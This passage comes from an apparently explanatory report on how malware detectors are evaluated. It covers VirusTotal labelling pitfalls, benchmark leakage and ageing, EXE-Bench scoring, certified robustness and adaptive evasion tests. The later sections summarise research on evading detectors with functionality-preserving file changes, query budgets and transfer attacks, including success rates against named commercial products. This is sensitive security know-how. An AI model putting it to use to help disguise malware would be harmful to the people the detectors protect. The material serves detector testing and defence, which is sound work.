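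The current conditions date largely from VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016). A vendor that wants to receive other engines' results must offer its own engine on the public site. New engines need a certification or independent reviews that follow AMTSO's testing practices. Users may not use the results to produce comparative figures for antivirus products, and vendors may not copy one another's detections without checking them. Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* quotes a Trend Micro executive who claimed that some smaller competitors were then using VirusTotal's data in place of their own signatures.

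AMTSO's *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* (2016) asks the certifying laboratory to attest that it didn't base its test on samples available from the scanner. Otherwise a vendor could pass by repeating verdicts it had already seen there. AMTSO also recommends that vendors not use scanner results in their marketing.

The technical objections to comparing engines on VirusTotal are sound. VirusTotal also has a commercial reason to discourage comparisons that would embarrass vendors, because it depends on them for its engines.

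### Verdicts that change from day to day

Zhu and colleagues also followed 14,423 Windows files that users first submitted on 31 August 2018. About half had at least one detection on the first day. The researchers had 65 engines rescan every file daily for 13 months and recorded 2.57 million changes of verdict. About two-thirds of the changes were part of glitches in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Most changes followed an engine update, but 15% occurred when neither the engine's version nor its update date had changed, and the researchers couldn't explain those.

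Fifty days after submission, only 9% of the files had settled, meaning that no engine changed its verdict on them again before the study ended. The number of detections per file is much steadier than the individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A label based on a threshold number of detections can therefore be stable if researchers choose the threshold sensibly.

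| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Files whose label changed during the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

With a threshold of one, a glitch in any engine can change a file's label. Yet of the 93 papers in Zhu and colleagues' survey that explained how they labelled files, 50 used this threshold. Most papers in the survey also relied on a single scan.

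More recent studies address the same problem on Android and macOS. *LAMDA* (2025), an Android benchmark, refreshed the VirusTotal data for over a million samples because old labels had become unreliable. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) examined 185 malicious Mac programs with identical structure and found that engines detected 143 of them (77%) inconsistently. Some engines may have been matching details that differ between copies, in which case they could also miss the next copy.

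### Engines that agree too often

Shared engines also inflate detection counts. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products that used Bitdefender's engine to some degree. When Zhu and colleagues grouped engines by the similarity of their verdicts over time, one group contained Bitdefender, G Data, ESET, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and eScan. Any two of the six had almost identical verdict histories on about 98% of the files. A file could therefore reach five detections, a threshold many researchers consider cautious, because of a single decision at Bitdefender.

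Similar verdicts don't prove that two products share an engine. Two competent engines will agree on most harmless files and most obvious malware even if they are unrelated. AV-Comparatives also lists no outside engine for some products, such as ESET.

Copying between vendors is even harder to establish. Zhu and colleagues counted how often an engine changed its verdict within a week after another engine made the same change. F-Secure, AegisLab, Comodo and Arcabit often followed others. They may have copied, but they may also have received the same sample and analysed it more slowly.

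Joyce and colleagues reduce the problem in EMBER2024 by requiring detections from at least five products with no known relationship to each other, such as a shared engine, a common owner or a public agreement to share data. This rule can't account for relationships that vendors keep private.

### Testing a model against its own teachers

In a typical study, researchers collect files with their VirusTotal reports and label a file malicious if at least k engines flag it. They train a model on most of the files, then measure how often its verdicts on the rest match the labels. The result therefore measures how well the model predicts the engines' verdicts. If every engine misses a piece of malware, the researchers will count detecting it as a false alarm and missing it as a correct answer.

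Bragança and colleagues labelled apps as malware if four or more engines flagged them, and reported an accuracy of 98.5%. Calling every app harmless would have scored 91.1%, because only 8.9% had the malware label. They chose the threshold of four by training models on versions of an earlier dataset labelled with thresholds from one to eight, and comparing the models' performance. They also treat high performance as evidence that the labels are reliable, but a threshold can produce labels that are easy to predict but incorrect.

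The choice of k also determines which files are in the test. In a made-up example, a researcher has 1,400 files and an already trained model whose verdicts never change.

| Engines that flag the file | Files | Files the model flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1–4 | 100 | 50 |
| 5–14 | 100 | 80 |
| 15 or more | 200 | 196 |

Many researchers leave out files with at least one detection but fewer than k, because they don't know how to label them. Others, including Bragança and colleagues, label these files harmless. The next table shows the results of both methods. Accuracy is the share of all test files for which the model's prediction matches the label.

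| k | Detection rate | Accuracy if files below k are left out | Accuracy if files below k count as harmless | False-alarm rate if files below k count as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 89.7% | 11.7% |

Without any change to the model, raising k from 1 to 15 lifts the detection rate from 81.5% to 98% because the harder files drop out of the malware set. Accuracy also rises if the researcher excludes those files from the test, but it falls if the researcher labels them harmless, because the 80 files in the third row that counted as correct detections at k = 5 become false alarms at k = 15.

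The effect also appears in real data. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) calculated that a threshold of 4 excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags in AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps. They then rebuilt two research datasets with different thresholds and tested the same type of detector on each version. On the last 18 months of one dataset, it scored 0.84 out of 1 with a threshold of 15, 0.79 with 4 and 0.68 with 2. On the other dataset, the threshold made no statistically clear difference.

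Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two because it keeps more of the difficult malware. It also produces more mistaken labels, so it isn't obviously better than five for every purpose. Researchers can avoid much of the argument by reporting results at several thresholds.

Most files that many unrelated engines flag are probably malicious, so a single model that reproduces those verdicts could still be useful on a computer that can't consult 70 engines. The labels are more informative if they come from a later scan. Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless only if no engine flags it on a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. A model that does well on such labels can predict from a file's contents whether engines will flag it once vendors have had time to study it, but it may still miss the same malware that the engines miss.

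### Every submission helps the vendors

VirusTotal exists partly to improve the engines it runs. It shares results with the participating vendors and may share submitted files with antivirus partners and paying customers. Vendors that contribute an engine can also get a free "feed of blindspots" (VirusTotal, 2025), presumably files that other engines flag and theirs doesn't.

This helps the vendors' customers, but it makes later scans a poor measure of protection against new malware. Suppose that 8 of 70 engines flag a new malicious file when someone first submits it, and 50 flag it a month later. People who received the file on the first day had only those eight detections and their products' other layers to protect them. A researcher who scans the file a month later and reports 50 detections greatly overstates how well the engines recognised it at first.

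The disguised ransomware provides some evidence for this effect. Zhu and colleagues made the files themselves, so vendors were unlikely to come across them on customers' machines. Even so, the engines detected more of them after about 100 days of daily scans than on the first day. By the end, 49 of the 65 engines detected nearly all the files made with one obfuscation tool, and 16 detected nearly all those made with the other. Some of the improvement may have come from engines getting better at handling the two tools in general.

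*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* notes that EMBER2024 includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Many products may detect those files today, but these later detections would not have protected the first victims. Sharing uploaded files with vendors also complicates experiments on evasion, because each modified file that a researcher uploads may help vendors recognise the next one.

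### What 0 of 70 and 60 of 70 mean

A count of 0 of 70 means that no engine, in the version its vendor supplied to VirusTotal, flagged the file at the time of the scan, but the file may still be malicious. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its malware from experts' technical reports instead of engine verdicts, and some of its samples from one family, Gigabud, had no detections. Attigah and Igbe collected 44,457 Mac programs that no engine flagged, but called only 25,835 of them harmless with high confidence, because the rest lacked enough other signs of trustworthiness, such as a known developer's signature.

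A later detection doesn't prove that a file was malicious all along. In the 13-month study, at least one engine eventually flagged about 81% of the files that started with no detections. But more than 90% of all the files that started with none never had two detections on the same day, so most of the later detections were probably glitches or false alarms by a single engine.

The count also can't show that malware would get past 70 installed products, so a VirusTotal result isn't enough evidence for an article to call new malware "undetected by all antivirus software."

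A count of 60 of 70 is strong evidence that something is wrong with a file, even allowing for shared engines, but it isn't proof. Zhu and colleagues applied the same two obfuscation tools to two harmless programs, a text editor and a simple sorting program. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the resulting files, which implies more than 40 of the 65 engines. Several well-known engines, including Microsoft's, McAfee's and Symantec's, seemed to treat the obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. "Malicious" can also mean something fairly mild. About half of the apps that Bragança and colleagues counted as malware were adware, which mainly shows unwanted advertisements.

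Even if the file is certainly malicious, detection by 60 of 70 engines doesn't mean that 60 products would have protected their users on the day it first appeared. The ten engines that didn't detect it don't necessarily belong to worse products, since some may have timed out or may be from products that rely on behavioural detection for such files.

### Good uses of a scanner

A multi-engine scanner is most useful to someone who has a suspicious file and wants to check it with several engines. Detections by several unrelated engines are a good reason not to open the file. Organisations can keep their reports private by using the service described in VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*.

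Scanners can also reduce false alarms. VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners* describes a programme in which verified software developers upload their harmless programs and the engines rescan them periodically. If an engine flags one, the engine's vendor receives the file and its owner's details, and can correct the mistake.

Engine verdicts remain the only practical way for researchers to label millions of files. Zhu and colleagues suggest submitting each file on three consecutive days, which is enough to identify and remove the one-day glitches. Checking a smaller sample by hand, or against experts' reports as *AndroTruth* does, would also help researchers find mistakes the engines share.

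## Research benchmarks: accuracy, ageing and resistance to attack

Researchers label their files, usually with engine verdicts from VirusTotal, and then split them into a training set and a test set. How they split the files can affect the published score more than the choice of model. Many near-perfect scores come from test files that resemble the training data much more closely than new malware would. Newer benchmarks also measure how well a model classifies files from later years and detects malware altered to evade it. Some models with the same accuracy differ widely on these measures.

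### From training files to an F1 score

In the simplest design, researchers split their files once into a training set and a test set. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common variant, they divide the files at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

Many papers sum up the result as an F1 score. It combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of alerts that are true:

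F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either component is low. Unlike the detection rate, it depends heavily on how much of the test set is malware. The table shows this for a made-up detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, tested on 1,000 malicious files and a varying number of harmless ones.

| Harmless files | Malware in the test | Precision | F1 | F1 for flagging every file |
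|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 90% | 99.9% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 91% | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 55,000 | 1.8% | 63% | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The detector is the same in every row. The ratio of 1 to 55 in the last row comes from *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), which treats it as plausible for company computers. In a test with 90% malware, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.95, so a high F1 there means very little.

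### Learning from the future

A random split mixes old and new files, so the model can learn from malware that appeared after the files it is tested on. New malware usually belongs to a family of closely related variants, and a random split is likely to put at least one of those variants in the training set. A detector in use hasn't trained on any variants of a family when it first appears. The random split therefore causes a form of data leakage, in which training includes information that the detector wouldn't have in practice.

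In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how the choice of training and test sets affected results for two well-known Android detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They varied only that choice, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware.

| Set-up | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
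| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2016, with 90% malware in both sets | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Putting the files in chronological order lowered DREBIN's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. In the last row, where 90% of the apps were malware, MaMaDroid's score tripled to 0.96, but flagging every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

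Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for testing detectors. Every training file must be older than every test file. The malware and harmless files in each test period must both come from that period, because otherwise the model may simply learn to tell old software from new. The test set must also contain a realistic proportion of malware. They chose 10% for Android, where estimates of that proportion ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

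Even a correctly tested model gets worse as malware and harmless software change, a process known as concept drift. To express this in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues calculated F1 for each month and took the area under the resulting curve:

Area under time = [(F1₁ + F1₂)/2 + (F1₂ + F1₃)/2 + … + (F1ₙ₋₁ + F1ₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

This is close to the average monthly score. Over 24 months, a neural network that used DREBIN's features scored 0.64, DREBIN itself 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. MaMaDroid would have come first by the best figures in the original papers.

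The network's lead disappeared in a longer test. The extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps and four years of test data. The network scored 0.49 and DREBIN 0.50, down from about 0.85 for both in cross-validation. A time-ordered ranking therefore depends on the length of the test period.

Windows malware seems to change more slowly, although the evidence is less clear. Kan and colleagues trained a model on the first three months of EMBER's 2017 data and tested it on the next 21 months. The model's F1 averaged 0.80. It fell noticeably after January 2018, but EMBER's developers had deliberately chosen malware that was harder to detect for their 2018 data, so some of the apparent ageing may come from the choice of files. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 of an EMBER model fell from 0.948 in mid-2023 to 0.905 in the second half of 2024.

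### Near-copies in the training set

Near-copies of the same program can also leak between the training and test sets. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined ten collections of programs converted into pictures, mostly by drawing each byte as part of a pixel. Researchers train image-recognition networks on these pictures, usually to identify the malware's family. In the published version of one collection, MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images had an identical or nearly identical image in the training set.

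Removing files with the same hash still leaves near-copies, because two Android apps that differ only in a certificate and a version number have different hashes, but their code can produce the same picture. When Larson and Leach kept near-copies from appearing in both the training and test sets, a standard network's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.3% on MaleVis and from 78.7% to 70.3% on another collection, MalNet-Tiny. They ruled out the smaller training set as the cause, because putting duplicates of the training images back didn't make the network more accurate. On Malimg, an older collection, accuracy hardly changed, although about a third of the test images had near-copies in the training set.

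The effect of leakage also depends on how the malware is represented. Larson and Leach converted one set of Windows malware into both images and EMBER features. They found near-copies for 19.7% of the images, and removing the copies lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. They found near-copies for only 2.2% of the feature lists, and removing those didn't lower accuracy. Models that use EMBER features may therefore gain less from leaked copies than image models do, but this comparison covers only one small collection, whose creators had already removed duplicate files.

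### What EMBER2024 changed

EMBER2024 splits its files into training and test sets by date rather than at random. Joyce and colleagues took the same number of files from each week and, within a week, discarded any file too similar to one they had already chosen. They didn't compare files from different weeks, so a program from the last week of training may have a near-copy in the first week of testing.

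Joyce and colleagues' main model detected 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate, and they conclude that the EMBER features withstand small changes over time. But the test set covers only 12 weeks, which is too short to show how a model performs after a year without retraining. Half of the test files are malware, so precision and F1 are much higher on this set than they would be on an ordinary computer.

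Two harder groups of malware give more informative results. One contains 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training set. The other, the "challenge set", contains the files that every engine on VirusTotal missed at first. Joyce and colleagues combined each group with the same 303,000 harmless files and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the model catches more malware. The model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the challenge set.

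Part of the drop to 0.57 comes from the share of malware in the test, which fell from 50% to 2%. The AUROC, which compares random pairs of malicious and harmless files, doesn't depend on this share. It also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954, so the model rated the harmless file as more suspicious in about 15 times as many pairs. The model did much better on the new families, although they made up an even smaller share of their test than the challenge files did of theirs. Malware that evaded the engines was therefore harder for this model than malware from an unfamiliar family.

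Other researchers test models that they keep updating. *LFreeDA* (2025) calls most existing Windows collections outdated and notes that they often lack the original programs. It takes malware from a public daily feed, starting in March 2024, and tests each model on the month after its latest update. This is closer to how a vendor would use a model, but it tests ageing less severely than leaving the model unchanged for years.

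### EXE-Bench's data and four measures

In EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues compare 30 static models on accuracy, ageing, resistance to attack and speed. They downloaded 749,986 of the original EMBER files, all from 2017 or earlier, and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. To measure ageing, they used about 43,500 files from a later collection called Speakeasy, dated January 2019 to April 2022. For the attacks, they selected 5,000 programs from the test set that weren't packed. A packed program's contents stay compressed or disguised until it runs.

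Accuracy at deployment is the F1 score on the test set. For ageing, Ponte and colleagues divide the later files into ten four-month periods, calculate F1 for each and weight it by the number of files:

Ageing score = sum over all periods of (files in the period / all files) × F1 in the period

They prefer this weighted average to the area under time because a period with few files can distort an unweighted measure. In their example, a model scores 0 on a period with two files and 0.8 on one with 100. The area under time is 0.4, while the weighted average is 0.78.

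To measure resistance to attack, Ponte and colleagues used automated attacks that change or add content that doesn't affect what the program does, from small edits to additions of several megabytes. Each attack could query a model up to 500 times and see its score. The researchers plot the detection rate against the number of bytes changed, then divide the area under the curve by the largest possible area. A model that still detected every altered file would get a result of 1.

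The speed score is e^(−t), where t is the average number of seconds the model takes per file on an ordinary processor. A model that takes a tenth of a second scores 0.90, and one that takes three seconds scores 0.05. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four measures.

### Two models with the same accuracy

The table shows six of the 30 models. The EMBER model uses decision trees on hand-built features, and the others are neural networks that work from a program's bytes.

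| Model | Accuracy | Ageing | Resistance to attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN, voting by fixed chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18, on images | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

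The EMBER model and MalConv both score 0.99 for accuracy, but the EMBER model does much better on later files and resists the attacks far more successfully. A buyer also can't infer one of these strengths from the other, since NGramConv has the second-best ageing score of all 30 models but almost no resistance to attack.

MalConv's ageing score of 0.52 is poor. Flagging every later file as malicious would have scored higher if more than about 35% of them were malicious.

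Ponte and colleagues conclude that building expert knowledge into a model through its features still works better than learning from raw bytes. The result supports this, but the EMBER model is the only one of the 30 that uses hand-built features. The other 29 are five neural networks and 24 variants of four of them. BBDNN also comes very close to the EMBER model on resistance without hand-built features. One likely reason, which Ponte and colleagues acknowledge, is that BBDNN reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it misses much of the material that the attacks add. Its score may therefore reflect these particular attacks more than its ability to recognise altered malware.

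The resistance scale also gives more weight to large changes. If the biggest change were four megabytes, for example, the part of the curve up to 4,096 bytes would make up only 0.1% of the scale. The single number hardly reflects small edits, so a buyer who worries about them needs to look at the start of the curve.

### Old files and doubtful dates

The accuracy scores in EXE-Bench come from a random split, so they have the first problem that Pendlebury and colleagues identified. EMBER's developers originally tested their model in time order. All 30 models in EXE-Bench use the same split, so the comparison between them is fair in one sense, but their scores of 0.97 to 0.99 probably overstate how well they would perform on the next month's files.

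The training data are also nine years old. Ponte and colleagues point out that others can run the same procedure on newer collections such as EMBER2024, which would keep the method current. But today's ranking is of models trained on software from 2017, and models trained on newer data might rank differently.

For the ageing test, Ponte and colleagues dated each file by its compile timestamp, which the developer's tools normally set to the time they built the program. This date can be false. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared the timestamps in EMBER2024 with the dates on which VirusTotal first received the files. The two dates were within 30 days of each other for only 22% of the test files. A deliberately cautious rule for finding obviously bad timestamps, such as zero or a date in the distant future, flagged 48% of the malicious and 33% of the harmless test files. Attackers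 do forge dates, but bad timestamps can also come from honest developers whose build tools replace the date with a fixed value.

When Raff and Kapoor sorted the EMBER2024 test files by timestamp, they got only 53% of pairs in the right order, barely better than chance. This is a harder test than the one in EXE-Bench, because the EMBER2024 test files span just 12 weeks and Ponte and colleagues removed implausible dates first. Ponte and colleagues also had no good alternative to timestamps, because VirusTotal had a submission date for only a third of the later files, and 45% of those dates fell after collection had ended.

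Forged dates change the ageing score little, because a file placed in the wrong period still counts once in the weighted average. Excluding files could matter more. Ponte and colleagues used only about 35% of Speakeasy's 125,921 files, and if Speakeasy's malware has bad dates as often as EMBER2024's, removing the misdated files will have changed the mix of files.

A more basic problem with reading the ten periods as a history is that Speakeasy's developer collected all its files in January and April 2022. A file dated 2019 is therefore one that was still around in 2022, not one sampled in 2019. The last period alone holds 18,864 files and determines 43% of the score. The score is best understood as a 2017 model's performance on files collected in early 2022 from a different source. The change of source may explain part of the fall from 0.99 to 0.78, and it would also explain why the best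 models' scores go up and down between periods instead of declining steadily.

### What the average hides

Ponte and colleagues give the four measures equal weight, so small differences in speed can cancel large differences in detection. The EMBER model takes about 0.14 seconds per file and BBDNN about 0.02. BBDNN gains 0.11 points from this difference, exactly as much as the EMBER model gains from its better F1 on later files. If speed counted twice, BBDNN would come first.

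Leaving speed out has an even larger effect further down the list, where one variant of BBDNN rises from 22nd place to 4th. Ponte and colleagues report this and provide an online dashboard where readers can set their own weights. A vendor that scans files on old laptops should reasonably rank detectors differently from one that scans them in a data centre.

The results also depend on the threshold. Ponte and colleagues' usual limit of 1% false alarms is too loose for most real uses, but the EMBER model also does almost perfectly at 0.1% on the random test set, so its lead there doesn't depend on the looser limit. For the later files, the researchers keep the old threshold and report only F1, so a reader can't tell whether a model began to miss more malware or to flag more harmless software, although the two failures would need different remedies.

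### What a certificate guarantees

Most of the models in EXE-Bench use methods designed for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given file within a stated limit can alter the model's classification of it. This is stronger than resisting a set of attacks, because it also covers attacks within that limit that have not yet been invented.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a detector that divides a file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose a file has 20 chunks of 32,768 bytes, with 15 classified as malicious and five as harmless. An attacker who completely rewrites four chunks can at worst reduce the majority to 11 against nine, so the verdict is certain to stay "malicious", but rewriting a fifth could produce a tie.

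The guarantee in this example covers changes of up to 131,072 bytes, provided they stay within four chunks. It doesn't cover changing a single byte in each of five chunks, although such an attack might well fail, or adding ten harmless-looking chunks to the end of the file, which could tie the vote at 15 to 15. A certificate guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, so it can also cover a malicious file that the model wrongly votes "harmless" by a large margin.

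Other methods use random variation. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random bytes from many copies of a file, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote of the results. It guarantees that the result will stay the same up to a certain edit distance, which is the number of bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Because the method tests only a sample of the possible copies, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Ponte and colleagues estimate that certification would take about 4,000 copies per file. They used 100, which already took the slower models several seconds, and had to shorten the files, so their scores for these models measure the voting method without its certificates.

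A certificate may also cover changes to a file's features, which an attacker doesn't directly control. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) guarantee that a detector's verdict won't change if the file's list of features changes only within a set limit. One small edit to a program can alter many features at once, so this limit doesn't translate easily into a limit on edits to the file. They also split their data randomly between training and testing, and took their malware and harmless programs from different collections, two of the practices that Pendlebury and colleagues had warned against eight years earlier.

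In EXE-Bench, the voting methods didn't reliably improve resistance to attack. BBDNN scored 0.79 without voting and between 0.45 and 0.62 with it. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the attacks added so much material from harmless programs that many chunks produced a "harmless" vote. The low scores don't contradict the certificates, because the attacks went far beyond what the certificates cover.

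The voting models also faced an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files prepared against other models. BBDNN still lost resistance, which makes that finding more convincing. But the apparent gains elsewhere are doubtful. AvastStyleConv, another network, rose from 0.01 to as much as 0.19 with voting, and the easier test may explain some or all of that improvement.

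## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

AV-Comparatives and SE Labs use the same staged attacks on every product. An adaptive test instead measures how well a detector resists an attacker who learns that a file was detected, changes it and tries again. Researchers have mostly run adaptive tests on single models. When they have tested commercial products, they have usually tested only how the product scans files.

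### Six steps

A sound adaptive test would go like this:

1. The testers state the threat model and the query budget in advance.
2. They collect malware that the detector catches, with the threshold set at a known false-alarm rate.
3. They decide which changes the attacker may make, and allow only changes that should keep the program working.
4. The attacker submits a file, sees the response, changes the file and submits it again, until it gets through or the budget runs out.
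5. The testers run the files that got through, to check that they still do what the originals did.
6. They report the detection rate at each number of attempts, not just the last one.

The second step matters because an attacker does not need to alter a file that the detector already misses. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of originally detected files that the attacker gets past the detector within the budget.

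A stricter limit on false alarms makes evasion easier because it raises the detection threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to lower a file's score as far. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, attacked MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. Their attack succeeded on 34% of files when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms and on 97% when it allowed 0.1%. A product that must keep false alarms very low may therefore be easier to evade than a research model tested at 1%.

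### How 99% becomes 40%

In a made-up example, a detector flags 990 of 1,000 malicious files, a detection rate of 99%. The attacker sees the detector's scores, and each attempt has a 3% chance of getting a detected file through. After b attempts per file, the expected detection rate is:

0.99 × (1 − 0.03)^b

With 30 attempts, this comes to 0.99 × 0.97^30, or about 40%. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell which changes helped, so suppose each of their attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding.

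| Attempts allowed per file | Detection rate if the attacker sees scores | Detection rate if the attacker sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 73% | 90% |
| 30 | 40% | 73% |
| 100 | 5% | 36% |

Every cell uses the same detector and the same original malware, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise a 99% detection rate while a researcher truthfully reports 40%. The researcher might also describe the 40% result as a 60% attack success rate, because 593 of the 990 originally detected files got through.

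Some real files are harder to disguise than others, so a real curve would fall faster at first and then flatten as only the hardest files remained. Seeing scores also helps some attacks more than others. Ling and colleagues' own attack succeeded more than 96% of the time, with or without scores, against two models that analyse the structure of a program's code. An earlier attack on one of those models succeeded 25% of the time with scores and 4% without them. Hiding the scores therefore hinders some attacks, but it isn't a reliable defence.

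### Checking that the malware still works

A file that evades the detector but no longer runs is useless to the attacker. If half of the 593 evading files in the example were broken, and the testers counted those as failed attacks, the detection rate after 30 attempts would be 69% instead of 40%.

Ling and colleagues checked a tenth of their successful files by running the original and altered versions in a sandbox and comparing the sequences of system functions that each one called. Malware often behaves a little differently each time it runs, so they did not require an exact match. Instead, they ran the original files twice and measured how much the two runs of each file differed. They set a limit that 99.5% of the originals stayed within, and accepted an altered file if it differed from its original by less than that limit.

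More than 91% of their altered files passed, compared with between 39% and 51% for an earlier method that rewrites parts of the program. Many of that earlier method's apparent successes were therefore worthless. Another method in the comparison produced only lists of features, with no program to run.

Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't prove that two programs always behave alike. A program that detects the sandbox and does nothing would pass even if its harmful part no longer worked.

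Many researchers skip this step and make only changes that shouldn't affect what a program does. This takes much less work, but Ling and colleagues also designed their changes to be harmless to the program, and up to 9% of the files still failed.

### Two models and four products in 2018

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) ran the same before-and-after test on two research models and four commercial antivirus products. The models were MalConv and a simpler one that looks for short byte sequences. The researchers couldn't name the products because the licence agreements forbid it in published comparisons.

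Researchers took 1,000 malicious files and made up to ten random changes to each one that a detector caught, rescanning it after every change and stopping if it got through. Only 3 files evaded the simpler model and 20 evaded MalConv. The most resistant antivirus product let 130 altered files through, another 215, and the worst 783.

The comparison makes the models look better than they are, because they flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of harmless files, and a model that flags more files is harder to evade. Those rates are far higher than any vendor could tolerate. The most resistant product had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. But false-alarm rates don't fully explain the differences in resistance, because the least resistant product had a rate of 5.7% and still missed most of the altered files.

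The researchers also switched off any cloud features that might have uploaded their files, and they only scanned the malware, so the 783 files might have met other defences on a customer's computer. The result is still striking as evidence about scanning, because the attacker knew nothing about the products and chose the changes at random.

In another test, the researchers hid malicious code inside 13,560 harmless programs. The two models flagged only 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points more of the programs than before. One product flagged 22 points more, perhaps because its vendor had written rules for this technique. A detector that resists one kind of change can therefore fail against another.

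MalConv's good result also depended on the attacker's lack of skill. When Ling and colleagues attacked a version trained on other data, their standard attack succeeded on 34% of files. When they used only the variants of their changes that had worked best, they succeeded on 98%. MalConv also scored low for resistance on Ponte and colleagues' EXE-Bench, a weakness that a test with random changes would have missed.

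### Commercial engines in 2021 and 2024

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, measured detection at query budgets from 10 to 510 queries per file. They attacked MalConv and a decision-tree model, using 500 malicious files. With more queries, the attack evaded detection more often and added less to each file.

They then submitted 200 malicious files to VirusTotal before and after altering them. The altered files evaded about 12 of the 70 engines on average. Files with a random addition evaded about 6, so roughly half of the effect came from engines that almost any change could have fooled.

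This was a transfer attack. The researchers had prepared the files against the decision-tree model and didn't revise them for any commercial engine, so an attacker who did might have evaded more. But related engines may account for several of the 12, and Demetrio and colleagues say their changes wouldn't help against behavioural detection.

Ling and colleagues came closer to a real adaptive test of products. They installed five on a separate machine and attacked each with 1,000 malicious files. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after they tuned it.

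| Product | Standard attack | Tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender ATP | 70.63% | 74.97% |
| McAfee | 48.81% | 52.49% |
| Comodo | 36.00% | 36.36% |
| ClamAV | 31.94% | 32.33% |
| Kaspersky | 11.29% | 13.36% |

Ling and colleagues checked whether altered files still worked, but only the files that had evaded the research models. If 91% of the files that evaded Microsoft's product worked too, the evasion rate against it would fall from 75% to about 68%. The attack changed how the program looked without changing what it did, so it couldn't have fooled a behavioural detector that watched the program run.

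The table was also a poor guide to which product to buy, even in 2024. The test used one family of changes on all five products, and a product whose scanner happens to ignore what those changes affect would do well even if it were easy to evade in other ways. The vendors have since had more than two years to update them.

None of this contradicts the laboratories' results, because in their tests nobody revised the files in response to a product's verdicts, and each product could use all its layers of protection.

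### What adapting adds

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what an attacker gains by adapting, using Android malware. The attacker was a program that saw only the detector's verdicts and could make at most 20 queries per app. It had practised on a substitute detector to learn which changes to try and when to submit the result. The researchers attacked seven types of detector with malware from the year after each detector's training data. They used only malware that every detector already caught, so that differences in the results would reflect the attacks.

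The experiment compared two attacks that used the same training. In one, the attacker altered each app until it evaded the substitute, then sent it to the real detector without further changes. In the other, the attacker kept responding to the real detector's verdicts.

| How the substitute differed from the real detector | Success without adapting | Success with up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Different training files only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
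| Different type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Different features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Different model, features and training period | 41.3% | 73.0% |
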